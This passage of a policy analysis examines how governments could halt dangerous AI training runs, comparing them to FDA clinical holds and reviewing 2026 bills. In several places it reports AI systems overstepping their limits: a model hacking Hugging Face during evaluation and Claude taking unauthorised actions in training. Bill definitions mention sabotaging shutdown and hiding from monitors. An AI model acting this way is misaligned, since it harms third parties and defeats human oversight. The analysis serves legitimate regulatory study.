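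The prohibition covers the data, though, so a developer can comply by changing what it trains the model on. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is lawful under these rules if its developer obtained the data properly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that these regulators may in some cases order a company to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data. Such an order would not be based on the model's abilities. This limit may matter more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which can use computer-generated tasks instead of people's posts.

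### Electricity, land and permits

A grid operator could interrupt a training run within minutes by cutting off its electricity. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more, including large data centres, to be able to reduce their use when the grid is close to failing. But the operator may cut power only to protect the grid, and the developer could resume from a saved copy of the weights when power returned, or keep training on its own generators.

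Environmental permits likewise depend on pollution. xAI began using gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis in 2024, arguing that temporary turbines did not initially need a permit. The county health department issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after xAI had trained a new generation of Grok there. Regulators or neighbours can ask a court to shut down turbines that break the rules, but a company that fits better filters or buys power from the grid can train any model it wants.

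Local governments have more control before construction starts. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. That month a judge in Virginia cancelled the rezoning for a project of up to 37 data centres because the county had not given the public proper notice. Members of Congress have introduced a bill for a national moratorium, but Congress has not imposed one.

A moratorium on data centre construction resembles a class-wide halt because it applies to every builder. But it also blocks data centres meant for other uses, such as streaming films or processing bank payments, and companies can still train larger models in existing ones. They can also build elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many operators went to nearby Johor, in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in Asia.

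## Do the reasons for controlling drug trials apply to AI training?

Existing law offers no clear way to stop a dangerous training run, so Congress would have to create one. Drug law is the obvious model, but the reasons for it only partly apply to AI. One reason is to make companies produce evidence that they otherwise would not, and this applies quite well. Another is to protect people who take an untested drug. AI training has no direct counterpart to them, although a model can harm outsiders before its release.

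*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may move to the next stage. A government can require tests without having a veto, as the Biden administration did when it made AI developers report their safety results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers are much stronger together, because a company that needs permission has a reason to do the tests properly.

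### The case for requiring permission

Supporters of a pre-market gate, a legal requirement to get permission before testing or releasing a product, think it would produce evidence that nobody has now. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Technology companies can treat fines as a normal cost of business, but a drug company can't sell a new drug until it satisfies the FDA.

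This leverage shrinks once a product is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. But a company that plans to launch more products still has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, and frontier developers release new models more often than most drug companies release new drugs.

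AI developers test their models even without an approval requirement. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. But developers choose the tests and decide how much to publish. An approval requirement would give the regulator a say in both, though it wouldn't necessarily make the tests better. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns from Anthropic's experience with its own safety rules that minor requirements can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the rules.

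An approval gate also puts the burden of proof on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It recommends a gate before such models reach the market, so that developers, who know most about their models, have to show that the models are safe enough. Without a gate, the public or an enforcement agency has to find the harm first, and the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that enforcement often comes too late to repair it. This argument is strongest for models with published weights, because developers cannot recall them.

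Supporters can also point to the FDA's files, which the agency was able to search in January 2003 to find all 27 trials. But a regulator can keep such files without having the power to veto training. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to notify regulators before large training runs, and recommends requiring permission only before a model goes on the market. A notification rule like this would need its own penalties, because nothing like the ban on unapproved drugs would back it up.

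### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter to his company. He had previously favoured transparency laws because the risks were too unclear to write good rules. He now thought Mythos's hacking ability had made one risk clear, and that biological risks and loss of control might soon become clear too. His preferred model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, though he also compared AI to cars and drugs.

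Under the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results. A government agency could then step in if:

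- the developer had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could seek fines, bar the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington at the time.

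Even so, the proposal is weaker than the FDA's approval requirement. A developer could release a model unless the agency intervened, and in one version the agency would have to go to court to stop the release. Another optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Officials who suspected a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed could then not act if the paperwork was in order and the evaluation was thorough.

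The June proposal covered deployment but not training. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might later need to be treated more strictly, more like nuclear materials. By the end of the year, he was also calling for a power to block training.

### What a regulator would test

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would work for frontier AI yet. They list the conditions that make it possible for drugs and find that AI meets few of them well:

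| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that its developer and others can keep changing |
| Companies the regulator can identify | A sponsor files for each drug it tests | A few well-known developers, but many other companies that adapt their models |
| Tests for known harms | Established measures of liver damage, for example | Few accepted indicators of catastrophic risk |
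| Testing that outsiders can see | Trials involve hospitals and outside scientists | Developers do much of their testing in private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers expect an approved product | Large training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power, but smaller ones may not |

The first condition matters because an approval covers a specific product. After approval, a model could gain new abilities from further training or from software that lets it use other programs, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Requiring permission for every change would keep developers constantly filing applications, while requiring it only for new pre-training runs would miss much of the recent progress. A class-wide halt would raise the same difficulty, because the regulator would have to know whether a danger in one model also existed in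 others.

Deciding what to test for is also hard. Researchers can measure whether a blood pressure drug lowers blood pressure, but a general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach best fits particular applications, such as a diagnostic tool, and that listing every possible harm from a base model may be impossible. For base models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

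Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers can make the same mistake, and a model may also behave better in a test than in use. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that nobody can estimate the probability of harms they haven't thought of, so an official certificate would give the public a false sense of security.

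This is a good argument against telling people that an approved model is safe, but a less convincing one against a power to block models that have failed a test. Regulators can find one serious danger without being able to list them all, and the FDA approves drugs knowing that its trials will miss rare side effects. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking suggests that tests for this ability, at least, are now more practical than Carpenter and Ezell's general doubts from 2024 implied. Tests for loss of control are less developed, because a model that deceives people might also deceive its testers.

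Carpenter and Ezell don't say the obstacles are permanent. American drug law also began without a general veto over new drugs, and the science of drug testing developed alongside later laws. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could start with lighter rules and learn from them, but admit that this is risky if society can't easily recover from the first serious accident. *Certified Safe* (2024), which is more favourable to approval regulation, also recommends preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

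### Delay and foreign competition

Critics of drug regulation have long complained that patients suffer while the FDA waits for more proof. Holds on cell and gene therapies have lasted about six months on average. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* predicts that an AI regulator would be just as cautious. Its hypothetical example is a medical AI service that could save many lives but that officials reject because it might one day give bad advice.

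In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) adds that developers often build a new model in months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A delay of even one year could make a model obsolete before anyone used it, and could keep a tool from people who need it for defence. According to the R Street Institute, when the government blocked Fable 5, a security researcher told a reporter that the supposed misuse consisted of questions "normal defenders would ask AI".

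An AI regulator would not necessarily be as slow as the aircraft figure suggests. The FDA has only 30 days to stop a new trial from starting. Carpenter and Ezell say that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments rather than the official decision. Drug trials take years partly because patients need time to get better or worse. AI tests don't require that wait, so the delay would depend more on the deadline Congress set and whether the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

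Amodei himself makes the critics' case when he writes about medicine. He says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he wants regulators to prepare for many better drugs designed with AI. He defends stricter rules for AI than for the products it helps invent, because he thinks AI brings new dangers that may appear very quickly. Someone who thinks those dangers are remote would have little reason to treat the two differently.

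Foreign competition is a bigger problem for an approval requirement on AI than for one on drugs. A dangerous drug trial in France mainly endangers its participants, but people can use a model trained abroad to attack American computers, and anyone can download it if its developer publishes the weights. Castro therefore expects an approval requirement to burden American companies without keeping determined criminals from getting the same abilities. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump dropped a planned 90-day review period after industry leaders said it would slow American companies relative to China, and the final order allowed 30 days.

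But regulators don't always compete by lowering their standards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States and later moved towards the American approach. They still think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because harm from AI can spread so easily. A gate in one country would reduce the danger from that country's models. How much this helps depends on how far behind foreign developers are, and a long delay would let them catch up.

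### Favouritism and retaliation

The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue by refusing permission could use that power to extract concessions. It cites China's algorithm registry, which began as a fairly light requirement and became a way to withhold approval. Castro asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could easily have held up all of the company's new models. These fears are reasonable, because the dispute was about how the military could use AI and had little to do with whether a model was safe to sell.

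The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, expects any vetting agency to punish companies that politicians dislike. But it thinks the improvised controls of June 2026 were in some ways worse than a formal licensing system. A regulator acting under a statute would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, and Congress would have defined its powers. The R Street Institute likewise warns that any later administration could use the same export controls against a company it found inconvenient. Rejecting a licensing system therefore doesn't keep politics out of these decisions, because officials can still use other laws.

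Large companies may also benefit from strict rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of proposing safety rules that would protect established companies from competitors, particularly those that publish their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports a gate, accepts that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers. Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds would spare most small companies, but a successful challenger would cross them just as it began to compete with the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests that approval regulation may work best when there are only a few companies to watch, which is a further difficulty because a gate could help keep the industry concentrated.

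### What can go wrong before release

Unlike a drug trial, training a model doesn't expose patients to an untested treatment. If a model could do harm only after its release, requiring approval before release would be enough.

Carpenter and Ezell explain how a model that is never released differs from a failed drug. The drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will steal it and use it for another purpose, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets a working product and can try to remove any safeguards. They ask whether regulators should therefore require approval for large training runs, for some later changes to a model, or for operating the data centres that hold it.

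The risk of theft is a reason to require good security before a valuable model exists, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring official permission for each training run. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights and training systems, test those defences regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. A regulator could enforce such rules through inspections and fines. Requiring permission would also let the regulator stop a company with poor security before it had anything worth stealing.

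Accidents have already happened during AI testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its model had hacked Hugging Face, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). An approval requirement that applied only before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

One incident cannot show how often such accidents will happen, or that requiring a permit for training would have prevented this one. A regulator reading the plans months earlier might have seen nothing wrong. Rules for the evaluation, such as how the developer isolates a model and who watches it, would have been more directly relevant. The FDA does something similar when it reviews the plan for a trial.

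However, training and use are harder to separate in AI. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt tasks and act in a computer environment, so it can cause trouble before it is finished. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in the summer of 2026 after Claude took unauthorised actions. A rule that applied only from formal testing onwards would not cover this stage.

Internal deployment is the most serious problem for a gate at release. Encode, an advocacy group, quotes Helen Toner's view that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their own models. She thinks extra barriers to release would do nothing about these risks and would lengthen the time when only the developer has access. Independent researchers would have to wait longer to find problems. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by requiring developers to include their substantially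 riskier internal models in public risk reports every six months. But a company could use a new model for months before the next report was due.

The drug-trial comparison is therefore most useful for the period when a model can already act but the public cannot yet use it. Regulators could require a safety plan before a developer tests such a model or uses it internally. The case for controlling the start of pre-training is weaker, because there is no model yet to steal or misuse. That case depends on whether developers can be trusted to stop later, when they have spent the money and have a valuable model.

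### Three views of when permission should be required

Some people think developers should need permission before training a model. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the AI Now Institute. Requiring permission first would let officials check a company's security and testing plans before it created a dangerous model. But they would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet, probably by the amount of computation planned for its training.

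The case for this view would be weaker if dangerous abilities usually appeared gradually and tests during training caught them in time. OpenAI's discovery in August is one case of a company noticing a danger before it finished training. Several years without thefts or escapes, confirmed by inspectors with full access, would be stronger evidence. The case would also be weaker if small training runs began to produce equally dangerous models, because a permit system based on computation would miss them.

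The Ada Lovelace Institute's approach would require permission before a model goes on the market. Officials could examine a finished product, and developers would remain free to experiment. More incidents like July's, or serious harm from a model used only inside a company, would be a reason to require permission earlier. The requirement would not be worth the delay if approved models caused harm about as often as others, or if the regulator's tests never changed what developers released.

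A third option is to let developers train and release models freely, while officials can still intervene in an emergency. This is close to the Trump administration's practice in 2026. Castro would rather have the government and developers test models together, and wants more money for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier have proposed a voluntary testing scheme. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

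People who prefer emergency orders should change their minds if an order came too late, for example because copies of a dangerous model had already spread. They should also worry if officials kept learning about dangerous internal models only after an accident. The June order came quickly, but it followed a report by Amazon's researchers, who had access to Fable 5. Outside researchers can't report flaws in a model that a developer keeps to itself.

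## What would the bills now proposed let a government stop?

Two federal bills from 2026 would let the government stop AI training. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a power over one developer's models much like a clinical hold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development across the whole industry. A better-known bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers systems already in use and would not stop new training runs. Congress has passed none of them. California legislators introduced several more bills on 7 December 2026, including one that would temporarily pause AI that improves itself.

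### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Rep. Ted Lieu of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after something has gone wrong.

The bill covers only companies that operate an AI system and offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These conditions exclude start-ups with no revenue and companies that use their models only internally, however capable the models are. If a company already sells a covered system, it is debatable whether an order could also apply to a model it does not offer to outsiders.

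The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the thresholds could change. But every order also depends on a "covered incident", and the bill gives the Secretary no power to redefine that. One of these things must have happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
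- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Under three of the four, the Secretary could act without waiting for someone to be hurt. The FDA, though, can stop a trial before anything has happened, simply because it lacks the information to judge the risk.

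The exception for testing may be the bill's largest gap. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the company could argue that no covered incident took place. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as work in "a controlled environment", which the models had left. But the exception also includes "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the drafters were probably not thinking of that case.

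After an incident, the Secretary could order action in proportion to it. The bill lists stopping inference (running the model to produce answers), ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. The list is not exhaustive, so a government lawyer might argue that the Secretary could also halt training. That reading would be strained, because every listed action concerns a system that already runs, and a successor still in pre-training has had no incident. An order to stop all inference would interrupt reinforcement learning on the same model, which has to attempt tasks to learn from them, but the developer could continue building the next model.

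The Secretary also could not use the AI Kill Switch Act against a class of models. An order goes to "the covered entity at issue", the company whose system had the incident. A rival with a very similar model could continue until it had an incident of its own. The bill does not allow the kind of inference from one product to another that the FDA made in 2003.

A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't settle whether a court petition would suspend the order, so the judges could presumably grant a stay.

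Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that comes closest to a clinical hold is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. An order could be partial, such as one that bars certain users or allows internal use only with specified safeguards.

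The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the bill by moving most of its computation to post-training. Many of the bill's reporting duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending, but the emergency power has no such minimum, so it would cover a well-funded new developer with no sales.

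The bill's wording may not cover a model that is still being trained. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much computation, and it must also be available or in use in commerce. A model halfway through its first run might meet neither condition. The bill is evidently meant to cover such models, because it defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained one "or initiated the training". A developer fighting an order would still raise the point, but Congress could fix the wording with a few words.

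The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or a user.

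The Commerce Secretary could use this power before any harm occurred, which makes it much more preventive than Lieu's. But the test is harder to meet than the FDA's, because the Secretary could not issue an order merely for lack of information about what a model could do.

In a hurry, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close for that. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and these limits would then apply:

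| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for an expedited hearing | 10 days from receiving the order |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days from the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days at most |
| Final order lapses | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

An FDA hold continues if the agency is slow to answer the sponsor, but under the FRONTIER Act, delay would help the developer. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts. The Secretary also could not make the order final, because a final order requires a provisional one still in force.

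The developer would also have protections that Anthropic did not have in June 2026. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so the developer would know what to fix, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met them. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

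Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an episode of the same length under this bill could end before any ordinary court review. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing the lawsuit would not suspend the order.

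Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years, compared with a maximum of one year for a first offence under the drug laws.

Obernolte's bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. This looks like a response to the events of June, but it may not fully address them. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that such a letter rests on a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk.

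To halt a class of models, the Secretary would have to issue a separate order to each developer, as the FDA does with sponsors, and each order would need its own finding about that developer's model. An order would normally also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so a competitor that had independently built an equally dangerous model could continue until it received its own order.

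The bill would help the Secretary identify which developers to send orders to. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and does not describe training runs. Because the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement, the requirement only resembles a default prohibition. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which a company of that size could easily pay.

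Other duties would provide better information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the larger ones would normally summarise the risks of internal use every three months. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least twice a year. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

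### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

H.R. 10538, a September 2026 bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would forbid a whole class of AI by statute. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. This would not require an official to issue an order or an accident to happen first. Of the federal bills, this one is the most like the ban on unapproved drugs.

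The pause would end when the agency was ready, but the summary gives no date. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by setting up the agency slowly, or end it early by adopting weak rules.

A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.

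*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the sponsors said none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a pause in some of its training the month before, though on terms it set itself.

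The main objection is that the ban would cover models people already use. Reason magazine published this objection in November 2026 under the title "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. If the comparison is with an average adult, the leading models of 2026 would probably qualify already. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, so including systems that only match human performance makes the summary's definition much broader than theirs.

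The sponsors could reply that current models are part of the problem. Casar said that AI companies had built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, which OpenAI's models had shown in July. But this reply fits badly with the rest of the bill, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban and has the agency oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. If today's models already count as superintelligence, the agency would have to destroy them, leaving little for the temporary pause to cover. A definition limited to systems well beyond expert human performance would avoid this, though regulators would then have to measure how close a model in training was to that threshold.

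### Stopping AI that improves itself

Some legislators have chosen a narrower target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Reason reported that Casar called banning it a priority for the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rep. Ro Khanna, another Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

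California's proposals are more detailed. On 18 November Governor Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include independent testing during training and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap self-improvement. Legislators introduced bills on all of these themes on 7 December, the first day of their new session.

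California Sen. Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make the leading developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. It would cap the share they could use for self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

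Accounts differ on whether the limits would apply from the start. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office could impose them only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) likewise reports that the office would act if it found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. It could then limit frontier research and delay the internal deployment of new models.

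Becker's bill targets a kind of AI work, whichever developer does it, much as the FDA defined its 2003 class by how a treatment worked. The bill would slow that work but not necessarily stop it. A separate bill from Sen. Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI, which would be a full class-wide halt.

Under both bills, officials would have to decide when ordinary help with programming becomes self-improvement, because AI already writes most of the code at some developers. A cap on computing power is easier to check than a ban because officials don't have to find the exact point where the forbidden activity begins. Companies would still have an incentive to label self-improvement work as something else, and Becker's independent evaluators would have to catch that.

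### The ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Its toughest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whatever their revenue. The bill would expressly cover losses of control like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 may not, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report a loss of control, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

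The California bill would extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the large companies.

The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), the office could also order a company to stop training a model in an emergency. Bauer-Kahan describes the orders as a response to an incident. If the final text also requires an incident, officials could stop a training run in which a model had broken out of its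 environment, but might have to wait if evaluators only expected it to break out.

The FRONTIER Act could undercut this bill. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. An emergency power to halt training does not clearly fall into any of these categories. California might therefore keep its power to stop a training run but lose the evaluators and reports it would rely on to decide when to do so.

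### Testing, data centres and a duty of care

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938, would set up a federal testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, and one that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could still release a model that had done badly. The programme would have to look for systems that might modify themselves to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would also draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. That monitoring could eventually help officials detect large training runs, but Congress would have to act on the plan first.

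Opponents have blocked another bill, which would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. S. 4214 would impose a national moratorium on new data centres but, like the local moratoriums, would not cover existing ones.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different idea, which would make companies legally responsible for designing safe AI products and would involve the federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).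 A duty to design safe products could affect training, because developers would need evidence of care from that stage. Whether officials could use this duty to stop a training run would depend on the final wording.

### After the November elections

Any federal bill that the current Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills in the new Congress that follows the November 2026 elections, and committees must start again.

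*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced plans for another House bill on 19 November. Earlier timetables have proved optimistic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

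California's bills have more time because their session runs through 2028. But Newsom is term-limited and leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

| Proposal | What would lead to a stop | Could it stop a training run? | Could it stop a class? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Not a new run | No | House bill, introduced in July |
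| FRONTIER Act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Only through separate orders | House bill from July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law itself | Yes | Yes | House bill from September |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Refusal to take part in testing | No, only release | No | Senate bill from 2025, no floor debate |
| S. 4214 | The law itself | Only one that needs a new data centre | New data centres, whatever their use | Senate bill, not passed |
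| Senate duty-of-care draft | A model the government considers unsafe | Unclear | Unclear | Under negotiation in September |
| California's ASSURE Act | An emergency or critical safety incident | Yes, according to press reports | Unclear | Introduced on 7 December |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | A finding that AI is advancing dangerously fast | It could limit or delay the work | Yes, among the leading developers | Introduced on 7 December |
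| McNerney's pause in California | The law itself | Yes, for self-improving AI | Yes | Introduced on 7 December |

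## What would a statute need for an enforceable pause on a class of AI systems?

Most of what a pause statute requires would have to be in place before a pause was needed, as the ban on unapproved drugs and the FDA's files already were in January 2003. An AI regulator would also need a way to check that a computation had stopped.

Existing rules contain few provisions that such a statute could copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

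Perez also classified 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nothing interrupted the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases, the system could have been stopped but nobody had the means to do it. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, the gap was mostly technical. The split is rough because two AI models did the first classification and agreed on this question only about 60% of the time. The split still suggests that a statute needs both a power to stop AI systems and a duty on developers to keep a working means of stopping them. The AI Kill Switch Act includes such a duty, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

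### Covering training and internal use

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want a long international halt to the most advanced AI, defines training broadly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a pause would cover more than pre-training.

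Even the broad definition leaves out improvements that don't change the weights, such as better instructions or more computing time for each answer. The statute therefore has to regulate internal deployment separately. Otherwise a developer under a training pause could use its best finished model to design the next one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds that once someone has trained a dangerous model, the government has to control its use, and limits on training matter less.

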